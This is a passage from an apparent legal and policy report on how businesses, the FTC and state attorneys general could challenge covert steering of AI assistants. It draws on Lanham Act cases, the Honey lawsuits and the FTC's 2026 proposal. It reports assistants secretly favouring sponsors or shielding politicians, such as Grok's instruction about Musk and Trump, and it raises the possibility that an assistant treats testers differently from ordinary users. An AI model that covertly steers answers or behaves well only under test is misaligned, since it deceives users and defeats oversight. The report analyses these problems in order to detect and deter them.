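A business that loses sales to covert steering is usually better placed to sue than the user who received the steered answer. Its loss shows up in its accounts, it watches its market closely, and it can pay for tests and lawyers. American false-advertising law also reserves some claims for businesses. But a business sues to win back its own trade, so it has little reason to challenge steering that doesn't reduce its sales, as will often be the case with political steering.

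### Why a seller's loss is easier to prove

In the book-choice experiment by Salvi and colleagues, nobody could tell which shoppers the concealed persuasion had moved to sponsored books, but sellers of the other books would not need to know that to show a loss. Together they would sell 593 books for every 1,000 shoppers, 19 per cent fewer than the 732 they would sell if the chatbot only listed the sponsored books first.

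A lawsuit is worthwhile only if the loss falls on few enough sellers. If 4,000 titles shared the loss equally, each would lose about 35 copies for every million shoppers. A vacuum-cleaner maker with one main rival is in a much stronger position. If a slight preference for brand A diverts 20,000 recommendations and one in twenty leads to a purchase, brand B loses 1,000 sales, and its maker can easily afford the thousands of trials needed to detect the preference.

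The maker would still have to rule out other reasons for a fall in sales, such as a price cut by brand A. It would also have to estimate how many recommendations the assistant had made, a number only the provider knows.

### The *Lexmark* test

The Lanham Act, a federal statute on trade marks and false advertising, lets businesses sue over false or misleading statements of fact in "commercial advertising or promotion". In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court decided which businesses may sue under it. Static Control made microchips that let other companies refill and resell Lexmark's used toner cartridges. It alleged that Lexmark had falsely told those companies that using Static Control's chips was illegal.

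Appeals courts had been using three different tests, one of which allowed only direct competitors to sue. The Supreme Court replaced them with two requirements. The plaintiff must have a commercial interest in its reputation or sales, and the deception must have directly caused the injury. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary of *Lexmark Int'l, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.*, the injury is direct when deceived consumers withhold trade from the plaintiff. Static Control met both requirements although it sold chips, not cartridges.

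Suppose a company secretly takes money to have its AI assistant recommend brand A vacuum cleaners. The maker of brand B should be able to sue, because it lost sales when the assistant misled its customers. The company that supplies brand B's motors probably could not, because its loss merely follows from brand B's. A user who bought the worse vacuum cleaner can't sue under the Act because it protects only commercial interests, though the Court accepted that a deceived shopper may have an injury in fact.

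A competing provider might have the simplest claim. If OpenAI broke its promise that advertisers will not change ChatGPT's answers, a competitor could argue that people subscribed to ChatGPT instead of its own assistant because of the false promise. It would need evidence, probably from a survey, that the promise influenced people's choice of assistant.

### Secretly paid ratings

Even a business that passes the *Lexmark* test must show that the advertising contained a false or misleading statement of fact. The closest precedent for a demoted seller is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Ariix, LLC v. NutriSearch Corporation* (2021). Ariix, a nutritional supplement seller, alleged that a well-known supplement guide had rigged its ratings in favour of Ariix's main rival, Usana. According to the complaint, Usana paid the guide's publisher and author hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in speaking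 and promotion fees in exchange for first place. Yet the first five editions stated that neither the publisher nor the author was associated with any manufacturer in the guide.

The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought the Act did not cover product reviews, however biased. The Ninth Circuit reversed. Judge Lee, writing for the majority, held that paid promotion is commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less than other speech. He called the decision narrow. A reviewer who merely fails to disclose a bias has not necessarily engaged in commercial speech, but Ariix alleged that the defendants had also lied about their independence and adjusted their criteria to suit Usana.

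Ariix could not sue over the guide's star ratings, which Judge Lee considered opinions. It could sue over the statement that the guide's makers had no ties to manufacturers, because that was either true or false. It could also sue over the guide's refusal to award it a medal, since the guide gave medals on two criteria that anyone could check.

By the same reasoning, an assistant that calls brand A the best vacuum cleaner is offering an opinion. To sue, brand B's maker would need a checkable falsehood, such as a wrong figure for battery life or a false promise that sponsors do not affect the answers. Steered answers can be accurate in every detail, as in Wu and colleagues' flight tests, so the promise may often be the only basis for a suit. This gives providers a bad incentive to promise nothing, since a broken promise of independence makes them easier to sue. NutriSearch dropped its statement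 of independence from the edition it published months after Ariix sued.

Vague promises don't help a plaintiff either. Judge Lee dismissed the author's statements about avoiding "particular bias" as opinion or puffery, and a court would probably treat Musk's claim that Grok is "maximally truth-seeking" the same way.

The Ninth Circuit's definition of commercial advertising also requires that the defendant be trying to sell its own goods or services, but the guide promoted Usana's. Judge Collins dissented because he thought the guide fell outside the statute. The majority left the question to the trial court and suggested that the guide's makers might have acted as Usana's agents. Tushnet (2023), in *agency liability theory satisfies commercial advertising or promotion requirement*, reports that this theory satisfied the requirement when the case returned to the trial court. A contract that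 let brand A dictate an assistant's recommendations would be good evidence of agency, though payment for a better position alone might not be enough. A provider that secretly promotes its own products clearly meets the requirement.

### The Honey lawsuits

Honey, which PayPal bought for $4 billion in 2020, is a browser extension that offers to find coupons when a shopper reaches an online checkout. It is not an AI assistant, but the lawsuits over it are a good guide to how courts treat businesses that say software has quietly diverted their income.

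Many YouTubers, bloggers and other online creators earn commissions by linking to products. The link stores an identifying code in the shopper's browser, and the shop normally pays whoever's code was stored last. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026) sets out the creators' allegations that Honey opened a hidden tab at checkout for a couple of seconds and replaced the creator's code with PayPal's, so that PayPal received the whole commission. The creators allege that, at least until December 2024, this happened even if Honey found no coupons and the shopper closed its pop-up window.

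That month MegaLag, a video journalist from New Zealand, published an exposé on YouTube, and a group of creators sued PayPal on 29 December. The video also set off lawsuits against Capital One, Microsoft, Rakuten and Klarna over similar tools, according to Black (2026), in *Orrick Secures Dismissal of Class Action Against PayPal Over Subsidiary's Marketing Claims*. The creators depended on these commissions and had hundreds of sales to study, but they learned what might be happening only when an investigator explained it. Businesses may know their markets better than users do and still miss steering when the only trace in their own records is a few missing payments.

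On 21 November 2025, Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the creators' complaint because it did not show a concrete injury that PayPal had caused, but she allowed them to amend it. Bloomberg Government's *PayPal's Honey Sheds Influencers' Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025) quotes her main objection, that the complaint did not establish that the creators "were in fact entitled to those commissions". The complaint had not described any of their contracts with shops. She also found that it relied on a chain of possibilities instead of plausibly showing that each plaintiff had lost money.

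Their new complaint, filed in January 2026, quoted contracts with Amazon, Dell and Bergdorf Goodman. Dell's gave the commission to whoever supplied the last link the buyer used to reach its site. The creators also hired an expert, who made two otherwise identical purchases, one with Honey and one without, through the Dell link of one plaintiff, Justin Tech Tips. The plaintiff received a commission only on the purchase made without Honey. A statistical simulation based on the number of sales put the chance of such a loss at 100 per cent.

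Judge Freeman found this sufficient and on 22 June 2026 let all seven claims proceed, including computer fraud, interference with contracts and unfair competition. PayPal had argued that some sales would never have happened without Honey's coupons. She replied that this might reduce the damages but did not affect standing. PayPal also objected that a test on one creator's link proved nothing about the other ten plaintiffs. She disagreed because the complaint alleged that the same software did the same thing to all of them. Her ruling establishes only that the allegations are plausible, not that PayPal took anyone's commission, and it allows the creators to demand PayPal's internal records.

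In *Memorandum Opinion & Order on Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2 June 2025), Judge Anthony Trenga of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia held that creators suing over Capital One's shopping extension had plausibly alleged standing. He relied on contract terms they had quoted from companies such as Walmart and AliExpress, along with test purchases and statistics. Their expert estimated that a creator with 50 sales had a 95.3 per cent chance of having lost at least one commission.

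The arithmetic explains why businesses find this kind of proof easier than users do. If every sale carries the same independent chance q of diversion, the chance of at least one diversion in n sales is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The expert's figure for 50 sales implies that q is about 6 per cent. For 100 sales the formula then gives 99.8 per cent, which matches the expert's result. Each lead plaintiff reported more than 500 sales a year, and at that volume even a 1 per cent chance per sale would make the probability of at least one loss more than 99 per cent. For a user who bought one vacuum cleaner, n is 1, so the probability of causation is just the chance for that single purchase.

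Judge Trenga cautioned that the statistics and test purchases might look different later in the case, and he let only four of the nine claims proceed. According to Claims Journal's *Capital One Settles Social Media Creators' Lawsuit* (2025), Capital One denied replacing cookies, the small files that hold the creators' codes, and settled in September 2025. The parties filed their *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2025) in December. The settlement did not decide whether the allegations were true, and neither case has yet produced a judgment that an extension stole commissions.

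These rulings are less helpful to a seller that an assistant has demoted, because nobody normally owes a seller a recommendation. The seller could sue under the Lanham Act, which requires lost sales but no contract. A shop that had paid for equal treatment in an assistant's shopping results, or a website entitled to a fee for each customer it supplied, would be closer to the creators' position.

### What Honey's trading partners did

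Affiliate networks, which connect shops with creators and distribute commissions, could penalise Honey without going to court. Three did so in January 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication. Rakuten Advertising expelled Honey, cutting it off from roughly 2,000 retailers. Impact.com suspended Honey's account, and Awin suspended payments after an internal investigation that it said had "confirmed breaches of our publisher policies".

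The creators allege that Honey obeyed the networks' rules when it detected a probable tester and broke them for ordinary shoppers. A provider could in principle do the same with an assistant, so passing an outside test may show only how the assistant treats testers. This is another reason for testers to include real accounts, and for an evaluator with inside access to compare the answers testers received with those in the logs.

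PayPal told the trade press that the code at issue predated its purchase of Honey, had affected less than 0.1 per cent of Honey's traffic and was no longer active. MegaLag disputes that figure, arguing that the affected share was once far larger and that PayPal could change it remotely. Only the internal records are likely to settle this.

The networks penalized Honey quickly, but the penalties did not last long. By May 2026 Honey was back on Rakuten's network, using new software meant to enforce the rules. PPC Land points out that the networks earn money from the companies they police. It also reports that, according to the creators' complaint, emails between Rakuten and PayPal show repeated violations of Rakuten's rules. MegaLag dates the violations back to 2020. An AI provider's trading partners would have a similar conflict of interest, because a shop that gets a fifth of its customers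 through an assistant may prefer to put up with some steering.

### The case brought by Honey's users

A week before Judge Freeman's ruling, another judge in the same court ended *Campbell v. Honey Science*, a lawsuit by people who had used Honey. The plaintiffs wanted to represent users in the United Kingdom, who may number in the millions. They alleged that Honey advertised the "best" discount codes while letting its partner shops decide which codes it offered. Their lawyer said his firm had also learned of the problem from MegaLag's video.

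On 15 June 2026, Judge P. Casey Pitts, who had already dismissed earlier versions of the complaint, dismissed it with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot file it again. They had asked for the commissions that shops paid to Honey. Black reports that Pitts found they had received some benefit from their purchases and had not connected the commissions to any loss of their own. Mealey's' *Judge Dismisses U.K. Citizens' Class Suit Over Deceptive Online Discount Finder* (2026) adds that they could not recover the money because the commission agreements were lawful. Bloomberg Law's *Honey Browser Extension Defeats Consumer Discount Deception Suit* (2026) reports that they also failed to show a right to Honey's profits more broadly. They could not get an order against future deception either, because they did not say that they still used Honey or planned to.

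The creators and the users complained about different conduct, so their opposite results do not prove that courts prefer businesses. The users might have done better by identifying particular coupons that Honey had withheld and asking for the difference in price. Another consumer case, *White v. PayPal*, was still pending before Judge Pitts in June. But users of an AI assistant will probably face the same difficulty, because they usually have a product that works and only suspect that they could have bought it for less, while a creator can point to a commission that went to somebody else.

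### Google Shopping and the cost of delay

In Europe a business can also complain to the competition authorities without having to show that anyone was deceived. Foundem, a British price-comparison site, complained to the European Commission in November 2009 that Google was pushing rival comparison services down its search results while displaying its own at the top. In June 2017 the Commission agreed and fined Google €2.42 billion. It found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results.

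Google appealed, lost in 2021, and appealed again. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that final appeal on 10 September 2024, almost fifteen years after Foundem complained. Foundem had shut down in 2016.

The Commission obtained Google's internal documents and analysed 5.2 terabytes of search results, which a small company could not have done alone. Foundem could start the process because it knew its own traffic and what Google had shown in its place. But the theory worked only because Google dominated internet search. A demoted seller would first have to show that the assistant's provider dominated some market, which would be difficult while several large assistants compete for users. An assistant's system prompt can also change many times in a month, so a decision that takes seven years may concern a version of the product that is long out of use.

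### Whether a rival speaks for users

Brand B's maker wants to sell vacuum cleaners, so it would probably be content with an assistant that secretly favoured brand B. It could drop its lawsuit in return for money or a better position in the answers, and users would still get bad advice. After the Commission's decision, Google let rival comparison services bid for places in its shopping box. That gave the rivals a way back onto the first page, but whether shoppers got better results is less clear.

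The Honey litigation also shows how a business can describe harm to consumers in terms of its own interests. For their claim under Washington State's consumer law, the creators had to show an effect on the public. They alleged that shoppers wanted to reward creators for trusted advice and that Honey had prevented this. Judge Freeman accepted the allegation for now, leaving the question of whether shoppers cared to be decided on the evidence. The users' own grievance, that Honey had not found them the best discount, failed in *Campbell*.

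A court can use a plaintiff's evidence even if it distrusts the plaintiff's motives. Discovery in a rival's lawsuit could bring out system prompts and advertising contracts that users would never see, although a judge may keep some of them confidential. A court order to stop falsely promising independence would help everyone who relied on the promise. Rivals are also likely to disagree about who deserves the top position, which makes it harder for any one of them to pass off its preference as neutral.

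A more serious problem is that a suitable rival may not exist or may not sue. If every large brand pays for placement, none will want a judge to examine the practice, and the small brands that lose out may be unable to afford a lawsuit. When Wu and colleagues had assistants promote payday lenders to people in financial trouble, the most obvious competitor to sue was another payday lender, which would have wanted the same promotion. A credit union that lost borrowers would better represent those people's interests, but it might never learn of the steering.

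Under the *Ariix* decision, a seller must identify a false statement of fact and cannot sue simply because it disputes its rating. This limits a risk that providers could reasonably raise, which is that companies would sue over honest answers because any ranking disappoints most of the companies in it. Rivals seem useful as complainants when a provider has taken money and denied taking it, and the market has a few large sellers.

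False-advertising claims under the Lanham Act are much less useful when the steering is political. In February 2025, Grok was instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, but no one obviously lost a sale as a result. A newspaper whose articles Grok skipped may have lost some readers, but it would struggle to describe Grok's answers as advertising. An opposing politician loses votes, which the Lanham Act does not protect. Judge Lee's opinion cites Justice Breyer's warning against letting a "purely ideological plaintiff" use false-advertising law to fight political battles in court.

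A competing provider could try to sue over a broken promise of political neutrality, arguing that the promise had attracted subscribers. The promise would need to be fairly precise. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a conservative media organisation complained that YouTube restricted its videos while claiming to welcome free expression, and the Ninth Circuit treated YouTube's statements as puffery. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" describes an aim, so a court would probably treat it the same way.

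## Deception: what American public enforcers can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against covert steering without identifying a user who lost money. It can also demand a provider's system prompts and advertising contracts before deciding whether to bring a case. In July 2026 the agency proposed treating some covert steering as illegal deception, but it concentrated on political steering, where its legal position is weakest. It has a much stronger case against a provider that breaks a specific promise about advertising.

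### Section 5 and the power to investigate

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a letter to Congress that the agency still applies (FTC, 1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. If an airline secretly pays to be an assistant's first recommendation, a reasonable traveller will probably take the recommendation for honest advice, and she might choose another flight if she knew about the payment.

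The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Free Press (2026), a group that campaigns on media policy, points out that the FTC also doesn't have to show that any particular consumer was deceived. In the book-choice experiment, nobody could tell which readers the persuasion had swayed. That uncertainty could defeat a reader's own lawsuit, but it would not stop the FTC from showing that the practice was deceptive.

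Section 5 originally covered only unfair competition. In 1931 the Supreme Court threw out an FTC order against a company that advertised a thyroid remedy as a safe cure for obesity, because the agency had not shown that the advertisements injured a competitor. Congress added a ban on deceptive practices in 1938, according to the textbook chapter *Chapter 24 Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, which allowed the FTC to protect consumers as well as competing businesses.

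The FTC's investigative powers matter at least as much. It can send a company a civil investigative demand, which requires the company to hand over documents, answer written questions and provide witnesses to testify under oath. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a judge to enforce the demand. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that an agency may investigate merely because it suspects that someone is breaking the law, or to make sure that nobody is. A user who sues has to make a plausible case before she can see any internal records, and a paired test may not be enough. The same test would give the FTC good reason to investigate.

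Another provision, Section 6(b), lets the agency order companies to report on their business even when it suspects none of them of an offence. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes orders that the FTC sent to seven chatbot companies in 2025, with questions about safety, data handling and how they made money. That inquiry was about children, but a similar order could require every large provider to list the system prompts that mentioned a brand in the past year.

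Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. In *Holloway v. Bristol-Myers* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC ruled that consumers could not use it to sue over advertisements for the painkiller Excedrin. The court concluded that Congress had wanted an expert agency to decide which cases served the public interest, and that private lawsuits would interfere with those decisions. A user who suspects steering can report it on the FTC's website, and an employee of the provider can send the agency a tip, but the FTC has no duty to investigate either. State consumer laws often let individuals sue, though usually only if they can prove a loss.

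### The LendEDU case

In February 2020 the FTC announced a case that closely resembles paid steering by an assistant, except that the defendant ran an ordinary website. LendEDU compared student loans, credit cards and other financial products. It described its information as objective and unbiased, and told visitors that payments from advertisers did not affect its rankings. The FTC alleged that LendEDU sold higher positions in those rankings to companies. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 and to stop misrepresenting how it produced its rankings.

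The FTC needed LendEDU's promise and evidence of the payments. It did not have to decide which lender offered the best loan or find a student who had taken a worse one. Every company that LendEDU had asked for money was also a potential witness, and an assistant's advertisers would be too. Advertisers know what they bought, and companies that refused to pay may be willing to talk.

Because LendEDU settled, no court tested the FTC's reasoning. The case also depended on explicit statements, and a cautious provider might make none. But the FTC has also pursued cases in which the format itself was misleading, including advertisements that looked like news stories or book reviews, and paid endorsements that passed for the opinions of impartial experts. In 2013 its staff reminded search engines to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones.

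An assistant's recommendation appears in the same plain text as the rest of its answer, so it seems at least as likely to mislead as an advertisement that resembles a news story. But without an explicit promise of impartial advice, the agency might have to prove that users expect it. The agency would want a proper survey and witnesses like the participants in the chatbot-advertising experiment who mistook advertisements for ordinary suggestions.

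### The proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply Section 5 to providers that secretly steer their models. President Trump ordered the statement in December 2025, and the FTC missed the March deadline, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The FTC released its draft on 1 July 2026 after a 2–0 vote. It has five seats, but Trump had dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025.

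The public had until 31 July to comment. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even a final version would create no new legal duties, because a policy statement only describes how the agency intends to apply existing law.

The FTC says that AI companies have used their marketing to tell the public, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". Its evidence includes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The agency argues that consumers believe this, citing a figure that they accept over 90 per cent of answers without checking the facts. As quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting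 deceptive steering of AI products and services*, it concludes that a company probably deceives consumers if it steers answers "toward unexpected objectives" without adequate disclosure.

The FTC accepts that a model normally serves several objectives at once and that users often expect this. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that a user can even ask for something inaccurate, such as an entertaining story. The FTC objects to an aim that the user neither chose nor would expect, which is close to this report's definition of covert steering.

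Under the proposal, the FTC does not treat hallucinations, which are facts a model invents, as deception when they result from the limits of the technology. It also exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce material that the Constitution does not protect. It is less clear what would happen to a provider that found a convenient political lean in its model, did not correct it and kept advertising the model as accurate.

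A provider can avoid liability by telling users what it is doing, but the FTC sets a high standard for disclosure. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and neither is a single notice that is later moved to the small print. The further the model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. Anthropic's original policy on Fable 5 would probably have failed this standard, because the company disclosed it only in the system card.

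The proposal is most aggressive on state law. Colorado rewrote its AI Act in May 2026, and the new version takes effect in January 2027. The FTC argues that a law against "algorithmic discrimination" may lead companies to distort accurate answers so that results look more even across racial or other groups. A company that did this without telling its customers would be deceiving them, so the agency says Section 5 overrides the state law wherever the two conflict. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, objects that this turns consumer protection against companies trying to obey state anti-discrimination laws.

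Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, points out that a company can obey both laws by adjusting its model and telling users that it has done so. Sayyed directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021 and supports several parts of the proposal. The agency says that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception, in a passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). If disclosure prevents the deception, it also removes the conflict between the laws, and the argument for overriding Colorado's seems to have little support left. PPC Land reported in July that no court had yet ruled on that argument.

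### Whether the reasoning covers paid steering

The principle in the FTC's proposal applies to any unexpected objective, although the agency's announcement (FTC, 2026) mentioned only "ideological objectives" and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked for comments on "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". Reed Smith's summary lists profit among the motives that make no difference, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) also treats the proposal as covering objectives other than ideological ones. The principle would easily cover a secret instruction to recommend a sponsor's vacuum cleaner or the provider's own subscription.

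The agency has applied similar reasoning to a purely commercial practice. In a separate proposal, it said shops that use personal data to set prices without telling customers are probably violating Section 5, according to PPC Land's *Retailers face FTC enforcement over undisclosed personalized pricing*.

The proposal's critics also object least to FTC action against paid steering. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a technology think tank, argue that the FTC may police only commercial speech, which broadly means speech that proposes a transaction, and they believe most of what an assistant tells people falls outside that category. Yet they concede that product advice "based on a hidden financial interest" may be deceptive, like an unlabelled advertisement in search results. So the FTC probably needs no new policy to act against a provider that sells recommendations,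 but it does need one to act against political steering, and the courts are much more likely to block such action.

### The case for the proposal and the objections to it

Supporters first point to how heavily people rely on these systems. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a national-security think tank, says that Americans use AI for financial and legal guidance and in medical decisions, and treats the integrity of the answers as a consumer-protection issue. Sayyed agrees that people deserve to know when a system pursues aims materially different from the ones they reasonably expect, and that a company's motive should not excuse keeping this from them.

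Szóka and colleagues think the market can handle the problem, because consumers can easily compare the answers of competing assistants and leave one they find biased. But few people in the bookshop experiment noticed the concealed persuasion, and two honest assistants often give different answers, so comparing them may not reveal bias. Sayyed similarly argues that alternatives don't protect people from a practice that is undisclosed and hard to detect.

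The FTC's critics have a stronger argument when they examine what companies have promised. American law permits puffery, meaning boasts too vague to prove false, and Sayyed considers most of the slogans the agency quotes to be puffery. If the FTC thinks customers read a promise of neutrality into "Like an expert in your pocket", he wants it to show this with surveys for each company. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major providers promise and concluded that the agency may have no viable case under the proposal.

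The FTC also has an awkward precedent. In 2004 campaigners asked it to investigate Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then the agency's chairman, declined because he saw no way to judge the slogan without judging the news.

There is little evidence about what consumers expect. Szóka and colleagues trace the 90 per cent figure to a report by Anthropic, which found that 8.7 per cent of users "[c]heck facts and claims that matter" in their conversations with Claude. That may show that people rely on the answers, but they might skip the checking because they are busy or don't much care. It doesn't show whether they think a hidden political aim or a sponsor has shaped the answer. The agency could find out fairly cheaply with a survey.

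A deeper objection is that no neutral answer exists to compare with the steered one. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint filing by those two digital-rights groups and a third, EFF, explains that a model's first stage of training teaches it statistical patterns in text, which are not the same as the truth, and leaves it unsuitable for most practical tasks. Developers then train it further on people's preferences between answers, and somebody has to choose the people and the instructions they follow. The developer never has an unaltered, truthful model to go back to. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) makes much the same criticism of the FTC. Sayyed adds that many different answers to a request for advice about a marriage are defensible.

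This seems right about political balance, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove that a model leans too far left or right. It matters much less when the accusation is that a particular payment or instruction changed the answers, because one can compare the same assistant's answers with and without it. Wu and colleagues made this kind of comparison by assigning sponsorship to airlines at random, and they did not have to define the ideal flight. An investigator with inside access could do the same by deleting one line from the system prompt and running the questions again.

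The comparison would also work for political instructions. An investigator could measure how removing Grok's February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump changes its answers, without deciding whether the sources it excluded were right. She would still have to show that the instruction contradicted something xAI had promised or users reasonably expected, and the phrase "maximally truth-seeking" may be too vague for that.

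The constitutional objection is that choosing how a model answers is speech protected by the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social-media companies express themselves when they decide which posts to show, and that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF apply this reasoning to the people who design models. They also ask readers to imagine an agency telling a newspaper that its ideology had made it inaccurate and ordering it to change its editorial practices or carry a permanent disclaimer, which most Americans would call censorship.

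*Moody* did not settle whether training a model is protected expression, and Justice Barrett raised AI as an open question in her separate opinion. Disclaimers are also difficult to require, because the government can make companies disclose plain facts about their products but has much less power to make them say something controversial about themselves. "This airline paid to appear here" is a plain fact, whereas a notice that a model puts ideology ahead of accuracy would force the company to accept the government's side of an argument.

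Many of the critics also distrust the agency. The FTC wrote the proposal on the President's orders, and Ferguson said the final policy would advance Trump's goal of "expanding America's global dominance" in AI. According to Sayyed, the illustrations all point in one political direction: "equity", "historical injustices", "left-wing ideology". The agency also exempts some safety limits without explaining why those do not deceive anyone. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the FTC would decide which views count as truthful. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that a later administration could use the same power against a model's answers about climate science or vaccines.

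Grok is a good test of whether the agency would be even-handed. The proposal warns that companies may be tempted to secretly alter their systems to further "their own or their employees' political agendas". The February 2025 instruction fits that description, and it protected the President. If the FTC made that instruction its leading example in a final statement, the critics would have much less to complain about.

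Courts can restrain an agency that uses its investigative powers for political ends. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on X. She found that the demand was probably retaliation for that reporting. The FTC appealed. This protection also gives a provider under investigation for steering an incentive to accuse the agency of political bias, even if the accusation is false.

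### What a specific promise changes

Even Sayyed and the other sceptics generally accept that the FTC can punish a specific false claim. Sayyed suggests limiting the policy to what can be checked, such as whether a system followed a stated rule, consulted the sources it named or avoided data it was supposed to. The agency already brings such cases. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate when a test had found it 53 per cent accurate on general text.

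A court can find the advertising for a book misleading without judging the book's content. The FTC sued Agora Financial over a guide to treating diabetes, and in 2020 a federal court in Maryland declined to judge the guide's medical theories but found two claims in its advertising misleading. One was that the treatment had nothing to do with changing the reader's diet, although part of it was entirely about diet. The other was that science had proved the treatment could reverse diabetes in 28 days, although nobody had produced a test showing this.

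OpenAI's promise about advertising is a good candidate for the same treatment. The company made it on 16 January 2026, when it announced plans to test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. It wrote, under the heading "answer independence", that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It also promised to keep advertisements separate from the answers and to label them clearly. Testing began in February.

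This is far more precise than a claim to seek the truth, and it closely resembles what LendEDU told its visitors. The FTC would normally presume that such an express claim is material, on the theory that a company wouldn't advertise something its customers didn't care about. OpenAI could try to rebut this with the bookshop experiment, in which labels and a warning made little difference to what people chose. But the promise may also affect which assistant people use. Someone who picked ChatGPT over a rival because of that promise has made a different choice, even if she never buys anything on ChatGPT's advice.

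The clearest breach would be an instruction to favour advertisers, either in the system prompt or in the training examples. A less obvious breach could happen by accident, if the text of an advertisement entered the material the model reads before its next reply. A question about running shoes might then get a different answer because a shoe company's advertisement had just appeared. The promise has no exception for accidents, and Section 5 doesn't require intent.

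Outsiders could look for signs of a breach by tracking how often ChatGPT recommends a group of brands for several weeks before and after each one starts advertising there, and by including similar brands that don't advertise. They would need several hundred answers from each period to detect a moderate rise. Companies often start campaigns when they launch products, and a launch also brings new reviews that ChatGPT might find on the web. The testers should therefore ask a rival assistant the same questions. If both assistants start recommending the brand more often in the same week, the reviews are the more likely cause.

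Comparing ChatGPT's plans with and without advertisements is less reliable. The plans may run on different models, so their answers could differ for reasons unrelated to money. And if OpenAI had trained a preference for advertisers into a model that every plan used, the comparison would show no difference.

The FTC could get much better evidence with a civil investigative demand. Companies that introduce advertising usually withhold it from a random group of users to measure its effects. If OpenAI has run such experiments and kept the answers, the agency could compare how often users with and without advertising received a recommendation for the advertiser. A clear difference would show that the advertisements influenced the answers, and no official would have to decide which running shoes were best. If the groups did not differ, the FTC would still want the training data and the advertising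 contracts, because a preference built into the model would affect both groups equally.

The wording leaves some gaps. A commission on sales through ChatGPT is not obviously an "ad", so OpenAI could argue that the promise doesn't cover it. The company might also make answers longer or less conclusive so that users stay and see more ads. That is arguably an influence on the answers, though it favours no particular advertiser. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. That claim would cover both cases, but helpfulness is a matter of opinion, so the FTC would have trouble proving the claim false.

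The approach also does little about political steering, because providers rarely promise anything so exact about politics. To judge whether OpenAI had met its stated aim of avoiding political bias, an enforcer would have to decide what an unbiased answer would be. If a provider promised instead that its system prompts contained no instructions about named politicians, anyone who could read the prompts could check.

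### State attorneys general

Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and its attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue on the public's behalf. In California, the attorney general can sue under the unfair competition law without showing that anyone lost money or property, and the court can impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. If a judge counted each steered conversation as a violation, the maximum penalty for 10,000 conversations would be $25 million. Colorado's maximum is $20,000 per violation.

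Attorneys general can generally demand documents before they sue, much as the FTC can. Texas used its consumer law in this way against Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's investigators thought the figure was probably inaccurate, and Texas did not have to find a patient harmed by a bad summary to pursue the company. Pieces settled in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing.

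The largest cases so far concern safety. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The attorneys general do not accuse OpenAI of steering answers for a sponsor or a cause, but they could use the same kind of law against a false promise about advertising.

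Attorneys general also have political aims, and most of them have to win elections. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers. Such a ranking is clearly an opinion, and the demand shows how easily an investigation of steering can become an attempt to steer a chatbot's answers.

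But the fifty state attorneys general come from both parties, and a provider can't count on all of them to be sympathetic. If the FTC ignored an instruction that protected the President, an attorney general from the other party could take up the case. The FTC's theory about Colorado probably wouldn't block such a case, because it targets laws that make companies change their assistants' answers. A state that punishes a provider for breaking a promise is enforcing much the same rule as Section 5.

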